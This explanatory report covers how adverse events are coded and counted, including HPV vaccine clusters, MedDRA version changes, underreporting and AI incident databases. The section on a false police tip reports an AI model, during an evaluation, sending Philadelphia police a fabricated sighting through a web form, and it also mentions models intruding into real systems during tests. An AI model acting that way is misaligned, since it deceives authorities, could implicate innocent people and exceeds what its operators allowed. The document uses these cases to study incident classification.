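After an HPV vaccination, a doctor who sees a teenager with headaches, dizziness and exhaustion may report the symptoms or a diagnosis. Suspected diagnoses included postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up; chronic fatigue syndrome; and complex regional pain syndrome, which causes severe and lasting pain, usually in a limb. Denmark had raised a concern about POTS, and Japan about complex regional pain syndrome. An analyst who counted each diagnosis separately could miss patients with much the same symptoms recorded under other terms.

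Rebecca Chandler and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre addressed this in 2017 with a cluster analysis of HPV vaccine reports in VigiBase. They used a statistical method to group reports with similar combinations of MedDRA terms. A report with dizziness, headache and fatigue could be grouped with another that had nearly the same list, even if only one of them also named a diagnosis. The analysts did not have to decide beforehand which diagnosis they were looking for.

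Four of the clusters, with 694 reports in all, resembled the suspected syndromes. Headache and dizziness were common in all four, together with either fatigue or fainting. Only a minority of the reports included a diagnosis that would explain the symptoms. MedDRA had good terms for everything the reporters had written, but a search for POTS would have missed most of the reports because they listed symptoms of a possible syndrome without naming it.

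The combination was also more common in HPV vaccine reports than in reports on other vaccines for girls and young women, even without the reports from Denmark and Japan. Chandler and colleagues left open whether the vaccine had caused the symptoms. Their method could find reports worth reading together, but it could not establish what made the patients ill. Headache, dizziness and fatigue are common in teenagers who have had no vaccine, and publicity about a suspected syndrome can prompt people to report it.

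Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*, grouped serious reports from Denmark between September 2009 and August 2017 to examine the effect of publicity. They asked whether the patterns reflected the symptoms people had already suspected or the greater public concern since January 2015. A cluster that grows after a news story may consist of real illnesses, but its growth is poor evidence that the illnesses have become more common.

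Researchers can test causation better with data that do not depend on who decides to report. In 2020, a Danish team used health registers to compare how often the same patients developed these syndromes soon after HPV vaccination and at other times. They found no significant increase after vaccination. EMA had concluded in 2015 that the evidence did not support a causal link with POTS or complex regional pain syndrome.

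*A Pocket Manual for Human Papillomavirus Vaccines*, a 2026 review, describes the vaccines' safety record as excellent after more than 270 million doses. For one HPV vaccine, it cites a US rate of 259 reports per million doses, seven of them serious. These rates don't measure how often the vaccine harmed someone.

The cluster analysis still gave investigators a fuller set of cases to examine than a search for one diagnosis would have found. Better coding in Study 329 revealed a danger that the published account had obscured, but here it revealed a pattern that needed a different kind of study to explain.

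### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder that appeared to come from a person. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the page had no description of a perpetrator.

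Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Police later found the model's false tip marked as spam in the site's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip never reached investigators.

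Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorted the actions into four categories of the company's own. One category was submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

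The author coded the events in the table from these published accounts, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations that maintain the taxonomies supplied the coding. For the last two columns, the author assumed that a database holds the event under this coding.

| Scheme | Author's coding | A search that finds it | A search that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Potential harm; violation of human rights | Potential harm to human rights | Harm that has occurred |
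| MIT causal | AI system; unintentional; after deployment | Unintentional events caused by AI after deployment | Events before deployment |
| MIT domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI system safety | Misinformation |
| OECD | Hazard | Incidents and hazards together | Incidents only |

The CSET coding is the least certain. If investigators had believed the tip, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person, so the most obvious danger is to someone's rights. But a discarded tip does not clearly fit as either a harm that has occurred or one that could still occur. Another annotator might decide that false information in a police system is already an intangible harm, and a search for harm that had occurred would then return the event.

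Under the MIT causal taxonomy, most annotators would probably name the AI system as the cause, since nobody told it to send a false tip. Timing is harder to classify. The event came after deployment, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available to customers since October 2025, but it happened in an internal evaluation, and an annotator could reasonably treat any test as pre-deployment. Intent is also hard to classify, because Anthropic did not intend the action, but the model filled in the form as part of a task it had devised itself.

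The event could also fall under MIT's misinformation domain, since the model made a false statement. The author coded it under AI system safety because the main failure was that the model acted on a real website without good reason. An analyst studying fabricated statements would miss it there, but coding it as misinformation would hide it from analysts studying autonomous agents.

The OECD's own entries suggest two different classifications for the false tip. In *US Officials Warn Banks of AI Model 'Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), its monitor labelled an event a hazard because the AI system could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so, which would make the tip a hazard too. But the tip could also be an incident, judging by the monitor's December 2026 entry on a romance scam in Taiwan. Bank staff and police stepped in before an 81-year-old man lost any money, yet the monitor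 labelled the event an incident because an AI-generated image was central to the attempted fraud. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's open problems.

### Dates, names and patterns

A correct category may still be too broad to help. The OECD lists the AI system's task as "content generation" in its entry on the romance scam and in a June 2026 entry on videos by fake health experts. The false tip was generated text, so it could receive the same label. A search for that task would then return the tip among deepfakes and other synthetic media, with nothing to indicate that an AI agent had contacted the police.

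The choice of date can also cause a search to miss an event. The AI Incident Database dates an intrusion by another Claude model during a cybersecurity test to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed its cybersecurity incidents. A database that followed the same practice would date the false tip to October, and a search for July events would miss it. The OECD monitor, which relies on news coverage, could not have detected the tip in July, when neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it. A database needs separate dates for when an event happened, when someone discovered it and when it became public.

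Searching by place could also fail. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations in its report, partly at their request, so an analyst relying on that report would not learn that the police were in Philadelphia. The police identified themselves in their own statement. To link the two accounts, an analyst would need details that appear in both, such as the unsolved murder, the model and the tip form.

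The original text would help with all of these problems. An analyst could find the event, whatever its category, by searching the narratives for "police", "homicide" and "tip". Later annotators could also apply a new scheme to the text, as the Columbia experts did. They could read the account with the company's name and any previous labels removed, then answer a few fixed questions that don't require guessing the technical fault: whether the model acted on a real outside system, whether it made a false statement, and whether anyone relied on the result.

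Anthropic's category, submitting a sensitive form, describes the event more closely than any category in the three taxonomies. It also covers a second case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. But it doesn't cover the false statement. With a shared vocabulary, a coder could record "unauthorised form submission" and "fabricated statement" as separate terms in the same report, much as a MedDRA coder does with fatigue and dizziness.

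Analysts could then look for combinations of terms across companies, as the Uppsala team did across countries. The AI Incident Database (2026), in its report on May to July 2026, already has a heading for AI agents that act on accounts, infrastructure or other external systems, including during evaluations. The false tip would fit there, next to the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes those intrusions to misconfigured test environments, whereas the false tip followed from instructions that did not rule out submitting forms. Comparing the cases could show whether the same safeguard would have prevented both.

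The caution about HPV vaccine clusters also applies here. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, so a large cluster of Claude incidents might mean either that Claude misbehaves more than other models or that Anthropic looks harder and discloses more. To tell these apart, researchers would need to search other companies' test logs in the same way and know how many tests each company had run.

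## What happens to the record when the terminology changes

Any vocabulary of harms needs new terms when new diseases or technologies appear. MedDRA's maintainers issue a new version every six months, but the databases that use it hold reports going back decades. A ten-year count of one side effect may span 20 versions, so it can rise or fall because the terms changed, even if patients' reactions stayed the same.

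### What a MedDRA release changes

MedDRA users request changes when a term is missing or seems misplaced, and the maintainers add requests of their own. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports 1,083 requests for that version, of which the maintainers approved 871. The list of lowest level terms grew by 577 and the list of preferred terms by 180.

Only some changes to the terminology affect old counts. Version 25.1 added "COVID-19 rebound" as a lowest level term under the existing preferred term COVID-19, so reports coded with it count toward the COVID-19 total. But the maintainers can also promote a lowest level term to a preferred term, or demote a preferred term to a lowest level term under another one. Either change moves reports from one total to another. If the maintainers change a term's primary organ class, its total stays the same but appears in a different part of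 the summary table.

Version 25.1 was a "simple" release, which can change only the two lowest levels. Version 29.0, from March 2026, was a "complex" one, which can also change the groups above them. RegIntelHub reports that the maintainers approved 1,042 of the 1,380 requests they processed for version 29.0. They added one high level term, merged another, and created no new organ classes or high level group terms. The release also included 255 changes to preferred terms that affected existing standardised queries, so an analyst who repeats a query after the upgrade may retrieve different reports from the same database. Simple releases can have this effect too, since version 25.1 included 202 such changes.

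Of the 85,668 wordings in version 25.1, 9,304 (about 11%) were non-current, and the maintainers keep them for old reports. One is "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea", which came from an older dictionary and describes three events at once. MedDRA MSSO links it to the preferred term Vomiting. An old report coded with it still counts as vomiting, but a search for the preferred term for diarrhoea would miss it unless the coder had added a separate term for diarrhoea. The maintainers also rarely reuse a numeric code, except when they rename a term, for instance to correct its spelling.

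MedDRA originally changed four times a year. According to *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* (2024), the maintainers moved to two releases a year after version 4.0 in June 2001. Users had complained that frequent updates took too many resources, because they had to recode and reanalyse their data each time.

### What organisations do with old codes

The simplest policy is to leave old codes as they are. Under the European Medicines Agency's *EU Individual Case Safety Report (ICSR) Implementation Guide* (2021), organisations should store each electronic report in the format in which they sent or received it, and log any later changes with their dates. This preserves what the sender reported. But an analyst who combines counts of preferred terms from several versions of the terminology may be counting different things.

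Software can solve part of this problem. The coder picks only a lowest level term, so a program can look up which preferred term it belongs to in the new version. Veeva's drug safety software applies hierarchy changes to existing cases as soon as a customer activates a new version of the terminology. Staff recode by hand only where a lowest level term's status has changed between current and non-current. No term changed status in version 25.1, so that release would have required no manual recoding under this policy.

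Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary* describes a similar tool, which requires system downtime but can first list the cases and fields it would change. Oracle's *Logic to Recode MedDRA* explains how the tool handles cases coded in both Japanese and English. If the two wordings differ and the new version moves either one to another preferred term, the tool replaces the Japanese wording with the English one. This makes the case consistent, but it can discard the choice of a coder who read the original complaint.

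No program of this kind can restore a detail that the coder left out. To recover it, someone has to reread the verbatim text and code the report from scratch, which is slow and possible only if the organisation kept that text.

Regulators generally ask for less work than this. Under FDA's *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards; Support for Version Update* (2017), companies must use the current MedDRA version for trials that start after 15 March 2019, but they do not have to recode earlier ones. An application for a new medicine can therefore include trials coded in several versions. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* says companies should at least name the version in every study report and keep a copy of each version they have used. It also recommends that they be able to recode older trials, so that a combined analysis can use a single version.

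Organisations that exchange reports must also agree on when to upgrade. In its *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, last updated in March 2026), the Danish Medicines Agency asks them to coordinate the exact date. Otherwise a company could send a term that the regulator's system does not yet recognise.

Researchers who use public data often apply one MedDRA version to all of it. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system*, on the drug etrasimod, applied MedDRA 27.0 to all its FAERS reports, which gives every report the same hierarchy. But FAERS lists events by preferred term, so the researchers could not check whether a coder had chosen a more specific wording.

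### COVID-19 before it had a term

MedDRA version 23.0 came out on 1 March 2020 without a term for COVID-19. On 19 April, the maintainers issued an extra release with 68 terms for the disease and related tests, exposures and treatments. O'Hare and colleagues list the additions that followed.

| Release | Date | New COVID-19 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0 | March 2020 | 0 |
| 23.0, extra release | April 2020 | 68 |
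| 23.1 | September 2020 | 61 |
| 24.0 | March 2021 | 26 |
| 24.1 | September 2021 | 19 |
| 25.0 | March 2022 | More than 50 |
| 25.1 | September 2022 | 11 |
| 26.0 | March 2023 | 8 |

Until April 2020, coders had to follow the usual rule of picking the closest available term. Depending on what the reporter wrote, they could have coded a case under a general term for viral infection, under pneumonia, or only under fever and cough. A chart of the preferred term COVID-19 would therefore start near zero and jump in late April, however many cases the database already held. Automatic updating would not fix this, because a report coded as pneumonia still belongs under pneumonia in the new version.

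The same thing could happen on a smaller scale with each later release. Version 24.0, released in March 2021, introduced terms for long COVID (post-acute COVID-19 syndrome). A patient who reported months of exhaustion in 2020 would probably have a code for fatigue, but a similar patient after the release could have one for long COVID. A count of the new terms would make long COVID appear to begin in March 2021.

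In September 2020 the maintainers added a standardised query for COVID-19, with broad and narrow versions. They advised users to choose the date range carefully, especially for cases reported after late 2019, when the virus emerged. A broad search may recover some early cases coded under less specific terms, but an analyst would probably have to search the narratives to find a case coded only as fever and cough.

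Uneven adoption of new terms also complicates comparisons between countries. The editorial *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation* observes that regulatory systems had different timelines and levels of readiness, which slowed adoption. If one country upgraded its software in April and another in June, an analyst could mistake the gap for a difference in when the disease arrived. Checking the version number would not resolve this, because the extra release was also numbered 23.0.

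### A decline caused by a split term

An invented example shows how much a count can change. Suppose a registry receives 200 reports of tremor every year, and 80 of the patients mention their hands. In the first year, MedDRA has one preferred term, Tremor, with "Hand tremor" as a more specific wording beneath it. Coders choose "Hand tremor" for only 30 of the 80 patients, because both wordings lead to the same preferred term.

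Before the second year, the maintainers promote Hand tremor to a preferred term. Coders hear about the change and now use the term for all 80 patients. The other 120 reports remain under Tremor.

| Treatment of the first year's reports | Tremor, year 1 | Tremor, year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old preferred terms | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| Move old wordings to their new preferred terms | 170 | 120 | −29% |
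| Recode every report from the verbatim | 120 | 120 | None |
| Count both preferred terms together | 200 | 200 | None |

Automatic updating removes only part of the false decline, because it can move the 30 reports with the specific wording but not the other 50. It also makes hand tremor appear to rise from 30 reports to 80. Counting the two terms together is the easiest remedy, but an analyst has to know about the split.

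A split can also make a danger harder to find. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review from 2012, uses the term signal dilution for cases where coders divide related events among so many terms that none stands out statistically. *A case report*, which compares MedDRA with the older WHO dictionary, describes the trade-off. Coders need many precise terms, while analysts need links between them so they can count similar cases together.

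### New terms, new guidance and new habits

Coding drift is a change over time in how the same kind of event is coded. In the tremor example, drift has two causes, a new term and a change in coders' habits. New guidance can also cause drift, even if the list of terms stays the same.

Swiss death statistics drifted when the official policy for coding causes of death changed in 1995. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* includes that change in its statistical model of the trend and estimates the factor by which to multiply earlier death rates for each cause to make them comparable with later ones.

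COVID-19 brought new codes and new guidance to death statistics. According to *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a Dutch study, WHO instructed coders not to attribute a COVID-19 death to another disease such as cancer. The software that codes Dutch death certificates included this rule from September 2020. If a cancer patient died after catching the virus, the recorded cause could depend on which rule the software applied, even if the certificate and the list of codes were the same.

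Coders' habits are harder to document because they may change without announcement. Coders may not use a new term for months, much as one centre in the vaccine audit by Kralova and colleagues overlooked an exact match.

Software can also preserve outdated coding choices. Many organisations use autoencoders, programs that match a reporter's words to dictionary terms, often using a list of previously coded phrases. If the list pairs "shaky hands" with Tremor, the program may keep assigning Tremor after Hand tremor becomes available. Someone has to review the list at each dictionary release, which reduces the time the program saves.

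A coding experiment could measure the three causes separately. To measure the effect of the terms, coders would code a set of old verbatims with both the old and new terms under the same guidance. For the effect of the guidance, they would keep the terms fixed and change the guidance. To measure habit, today's coders would recode the verbatims using their predecessors' terms and guidance, and researchers would compare the new codes with the original ones. Any differences would include ordinary disagreement between coders, so researchers would also need to know how often two coders from the same period disagree.

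Little evidence of this kind exists for MedDRA. According to the 2012 review, more terms might improve agreement, because coders could find closer matches, or worsen it, because vague complaints would become harder to place. Nobody had studied which effect was larger.

### The move from older dictionaries

Organisations faced a much larger change when they first adopted MedDRA. To help them convert their data, MedDRA's first release included codes from WHO's reaction dictionary (WHO-ART), FDA's thesaurus (COSTART), the Japanese list and several others. The COSTART term for nausea, for example, corresponded to the MedDRA preferred term Nausea.

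When an organisation converted its reports to MedDRA, its count of an event could change even if every wording was matched correctly. MedDRA MSSO explains that the new hierarchy was unique to MedDRA, so a wording from an older dictionary could end up under a different preferred term.

The maintainers never updated the old codes. They removed them in version 15.0 because most organisations had finished converting their data. Anyone who finds unconverted data today needs an earlier copy of MedDRA to use the old codes. MedDRA MSSO gives no estimate of how often conversion lost or distorted data. A registry that still has the reporters' original wording could estimate this by coding a sample in both the old dictionary and MedDRA.

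### How statisticians bridge a change of codes

Statisticians who study causes of death already do this. When a country adopts a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), they can take one large set of death certificates and code it under both the old and the new rules. This is called bridge coding. For each cause of death, they calculate:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new coding / deaths under the old coding

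*Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* uses both the ninth and tenth editions of the ICD to identify children's chronic conditions in 56,099 US deaths from 1996. Deaths from neurological and neuromuscular conditions fell from 2,466 under the ninth edition to 2,337 under the tenth, a ratio of 0.95, while cancer deaths rose from 2,443 to 2,549, a ratio of 1.04. If these ratios held in later years, the switch alone would make deaths from neurological conditions appear to fall by about 5%, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

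This method is imprecise for rare causes. The same comparison found six deaths related to dependence on medical technology under each edition, a ratio of 1, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.32 to 3.10. A ratio of 1 can also hide movement in both directions. If 100 deaths leave a category and 100 others enter it, the total stays the same even though the category now means something different.

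*Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* reports that the United States and England and Wales have used bridge coding at every change of edition since the eighth. Most European countries had not used it, and they could not simply borrow another country's ratios, because doctors report deaths and coders interpret the rules differently from country to country.

Estimating the jump from the trend itself takes less work than bridge coding. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* compared the two methods in Canada and Italy. Both showed the same causes rising or falling, but by different amounts, possibly because both countries had left some records out of the bridge coding, probably the hardest ones to code. The trend method works best when the real trend is fairly smooth. The trend in AI incidents may not be, since a popular new product can cause a real jump just as a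 taxonomy changes.

### AI categories tied to a technology

Itching is the same complaint today as it was in 1999, but the technology in an AI system can become obsolete within a few years. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy based on methods from before transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They offer this as an illustration, not a count. In such a taxonomy, every named category would shrink while "other" grew, and the data would not show which new technology was responsible.

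The technical scheme GMF dates from 2023 and does include transformers. That label may now be too broad to be useful, because it would cover both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and an agent that sends a false tip to the police. If the maintainers split it, say into chatbots and agents, they would face the tremor problem, because annotators would have to reread old incidents to decide where each one belonged.

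Categories of harm should last longer, since a broken leg is a physical injury whether a simple robot or a language model caused it. But their maintainers revise them too. The AI Incident Database keeps labels from the current version of the CSET scheme, CSETv1, separate from those made under an earlier version, CSETv0. The MIT domain taxonomy, which extends a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, had 23 subdomains when it was published in 2024. Its maintainers have since added a 24th for risks from interactions between AI systems. An annotator using the original list would have had to put such an incident under another subdomain, as coders did with early COVID-19 cases.

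Partial annotation can create false trends even when the taxonomy stays the same. Suppose 100 similar incidents occur in each of two years, and annotators label 90 from the first year but only 30 from the second. A chart of the labelled incidents would show a fall of two-thirds. Any chart of trends in the AI Incident Database's human labels therefore needs to show how many incidents from each year the annotators had examined.

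The language-model tool that classified the whole database under the MIT taxonomies avoids this gap. But its results may change when its developers revise the instructions or switch to a new model, which is effectively a new coder. Even the same model can be inconsistent, as Xue and colleagues found with MedDRA.

### What it would cost to keep AI records comparable

Version stamps are the easiest precaution. Drug reports already have a field for the MedDRA version. An AI incident record would need the version of the taxonomy and of the annotation guidelines, the date of the label, and the annotator or model that assigned it. The maintainers would have to change the version number whenever they changed the taxonomy, to avoid the ambiguity of MedDRA 23.0. Analysts could tell from the stamps that two labels may not be comparable, but couldn't use them to convert one label into the other.

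If the maintainers keep retired categories and never reuse their codes, they can convert some old records by linking each retired category to its replacement. This makes the list longer and more cluttered. MedDRA, for example, has 9,304 non-current wordings. The links work well when two categories merge or one is renamed, but a split category has no single replacement, so someone has to read its incidents again.

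Double coding takes the most work because people have to do it at every major revision. In the October 2025 count, the AI Incident Database's 1,200 incidents averaged 50 for each MIT subdomain. A 10% sample would contain only about five per subdomain, too few for a useful ratio, so recoding everything would make more sense for a database of this size. At an assumed 15 minutes per incident, that would take 300 hours, or about two months of work for one person. The annotators would also need the original articles, so the database would have to keep copies in case publishers took them down.

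A language model could do the work much faster. To measure the effect of the new taxonomy alone, researchers would have to run the same model once with the old categories and once with the new ones. If they changed the model as well, they would also need to run the new model with the old categories to separate the two effects.

Each jurisdiction would need its own double-coded sample. Experience with death certificates suggests that a ratio estimated from California's reports might not be accurate for the EU's, because the laws cover different events and staff may interpret the same category differently.

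## How many events go unreported

Careful coding and version records help only with the reports that a database receives, and most suspected drug reactions never reach one. Some researchers estimate how many reports are missing by counting reactions independently, for example by reviewing the notes of every patient on a ward, and then checking how many of those reactions were reported. Others look for the reasons by surveying doctors, nurses and pharmacists about what stops them from reporting.

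### Comparing reports with an independent count

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions. They expressed each result as:

underreporting = 1 − (reactions reported / reactions found)

The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so in a typical study about six of every 100 reactions reached a reporting system. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. That range greatly affects any estimate of reactions from reports, because each report represents between five and six reactions at 82% and 50 at 98%.

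Serious reactions were not always more likely to be reported. In five general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

Hazell and Shakir included studies of any method and setting, so their median combines quite different kinds of counts. All the studies are also at least 20 years old. Even in an intensive search, researchers miss reactions that nobody wrote down, which makes underreporting look smaller than it is. They may also overestimate underreporting by blaming a drug for symptoms of the patient's illness.

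Later reviews tend to repeat these old estimates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites the 94% figure, but it also describes counts for specific reactions, where the share reported varies widely. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions, but a centre that studies these reactions is probably better than most at reporting them.

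*Does the risk of hypersensitivity reactions to iopromide differ by sex* compares two sources of data on iopromide, a contrast agent used in medical scans. In observational studies, 0.62% of patients had a hypersensitivity reaction. In the company's safety database, which relies mostly on spontaneous reports, the rate was 0.015%. Underreporting would be about 98% if both sources had covered the same kinds of event, but the studies had standard rules for recording every adverse event, so they probably included mild rashes that few doctors would report.

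### Why health professionals do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting, known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers extended it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses the longer list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. The last column of the table gives the average share of respondents who cited each reason, in the studies that mentioned it.

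| Reason | What it means | Studies that mention it | Respondents who cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on the market are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
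| No form | The reporting form was not available | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after an earlier report | 9% | 29% |

The number of studies that mention a reason depends partly on what the researchers chose to ask. Only a third of the studies mention missing forms, but in those studies respondents cited the problem about as often as ignorance. An agency that relied on the number of studies would spend its money on training, although an easier form might help as much. Training increases reporting, according to García-Abeijon and colleagues, but the effect fades, so agencies have to repeat the training.

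None of the 65 studies described the people who did not respond to its survey, and response rates ranged from 16% to 100%. This is a serious weakness, because a doctor who never reports reactions may well ignore a questionnaire about reporting them. Only three studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not.

Surveys also can't show how many reactions go unreported. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about 42% of health professionals had reported a reaction in the past 12 months, while a third did not know how to report one. A doctor who saw 20 reactions and reported one would count toward the 42%.

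Several of these reasons probably apply to AI incidents as well. Someone who receives bad advice from a chatbot may not know that a public database accepts reports, or may doubt that the chatbot was to blame. Most people harmed by AI also have no equivalent of a doctor or pharmacist who might recognise the problem and report it for them.

### Reports per million people

Countries differ greatly in how much they report. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, VigiBase receives 43.7% of its reports from the Americas and only 1.6% from WHO's African region, which has roughly a seventh of the world's people.

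Dhakal's master's thesis, *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025), compared VigiBase reporting rates from 2010 to 2022 with an index of health, education and income. Countries that scored higher reported more, but the index accounted for less than half of the variation. In an earlier study that Dhakal cites, high-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million people a year and low-income countries between 0 and 21, so some rich countries had lower reporting rates than some poor ones.

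Countries that report more do not necessarily send better reports. In the most developed group of countries, 82% of reports fell below Dhakal's threshold for completeness, compared with 44% in the least developed group. This may be partly because many US reports reach VigiBase without a narrative. Consumers also sent 47% of reports in the most developed group, compared with 14% in the least developed group, where physicians and pharmacists sent most reports.

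A national programme can quickly change the reporting rate. *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program* describes an effort in Tanzania, where reports rose from 2 per million people in 2018 to 85 per million in 2019. Ghana went from 13 per million in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. Tanzania's roughly 40-fold rise in a year reflects more reporting, not an equal rise in harm from medicines. Both countries were still below the 200 reports per million that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre expects.

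The effect of a change in the law is harder to measure. EU legislation in 2012 gave patients a legal basis for reporting reactions themselves. Valinciute-Jankauskiene and Kubiliene (2021), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting by Patients in 12 European Countries*, found that reports increased in every country they studied that introduced patient reporting in 2012 or 2013. The increase may not be due to the law, because *Trends in adverse drug reaction reporting in eight selected countries* (2025) found that reports also rose in countries where patients could already report. Between 2012 and 2022, reports rose significantly in every country except Belgium, with average increases ranging from 10% a year in Canada to 32% in Lithuania, enough to multiply Lithuania's reports about 16-fold in a decade. In five of the eight countries, serious reports also became a smaller share of the total.

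An official request to watch a medicine more closely may do little at first to increase reporting. The EU keeps a list of medicines under additional monitoring, partly to encourage reports about them. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, examined 11 substances and found no immediate jump in reports when the EU added them to the list, but some gradual increase.

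The largest surge came with the COVID-19 vaccines, which account for 57.8% of all reports in VAERS, the US vaccine database, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. Huge numbers of people received the vaccines in a short time, while public attention was intense. An analyst who searched only FAERS would see almost no surge, because the United States sends vaccine reports to VAERS and the same vaccines account for only 0.3% of reports in FAERS.

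### Why a count of reports can rise

A simple formula separates the influences on a count:

reports = exposure × risk per unit of exposure × share of events reported

Abraham and colleagues name the same three influences on AI incident counts. Exposure is the amount of use during which an event could have occurred. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes safer while reports about it quadruple.

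| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 5 | 20 |

An analyst who knew the number of conversations would calculate 0.05 reports per million in both years. This is closer to the truth than a fourfold rise, but it still hides the improvement, because people reported a larger share of events in the second year. Dividing by exposure does not correct for underreporting, although underreporting can cancel out of some ratios if it affects the numerator and denominator equally.

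Exposure is hard to measure even for medicines. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* divides reports by the number of people with at least one outpatient prescription in a year. That number leaves out people who took medicines only in hospital or bought them without a prescription. It also includes people who never took what their doctor prescribed, and counts someone with one prescription the same as someone who takes six medicines every day.

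### Self-driving cars as a test of news-based counts

California offers a rare chance to check a news-based count of AI incidents against a mandatory one. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous miles each year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mainly from news stories. They say the two datasets overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74.

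The database recorded no more than four incidents in any month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in step. One count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The estimate is imprecise because it covers so few months. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

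Slow reporting could have caused the mismatch, since the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues therefore shifted one series against the other by up to six months. A two-month shift gave the best match, but it raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no evidence of incidents, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to a persistent problem that safeguards may or may not contain. A month's phase depends on how its incident count compared with the average and whether the count was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which is barely better than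 chance.

Part of this poor result comes from the phase rules, which put any month without an incident into the "no evidence" phase. The news-based series had 46 such months, but the DMV series had none in that phase, so those months could never match. The 15.3% agreement is 13 months, a third of the 39 that could match. That is still low, but a kappa of 0.062 makes the news-based series look a little worse than it was.

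A third comparison used an algorithm to find change points, the dates when a series shifts to a different level. The news-based series had three and the DMV series had five, but only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. The DMV series also shifted in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues suggest that these three shifts reflect the suspension of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, and changes in testing during the pandemic. The timing does not quite match the Cruise explanation, because the collision that led to the company's withdrawal happened in October 2023, two months after the change point.

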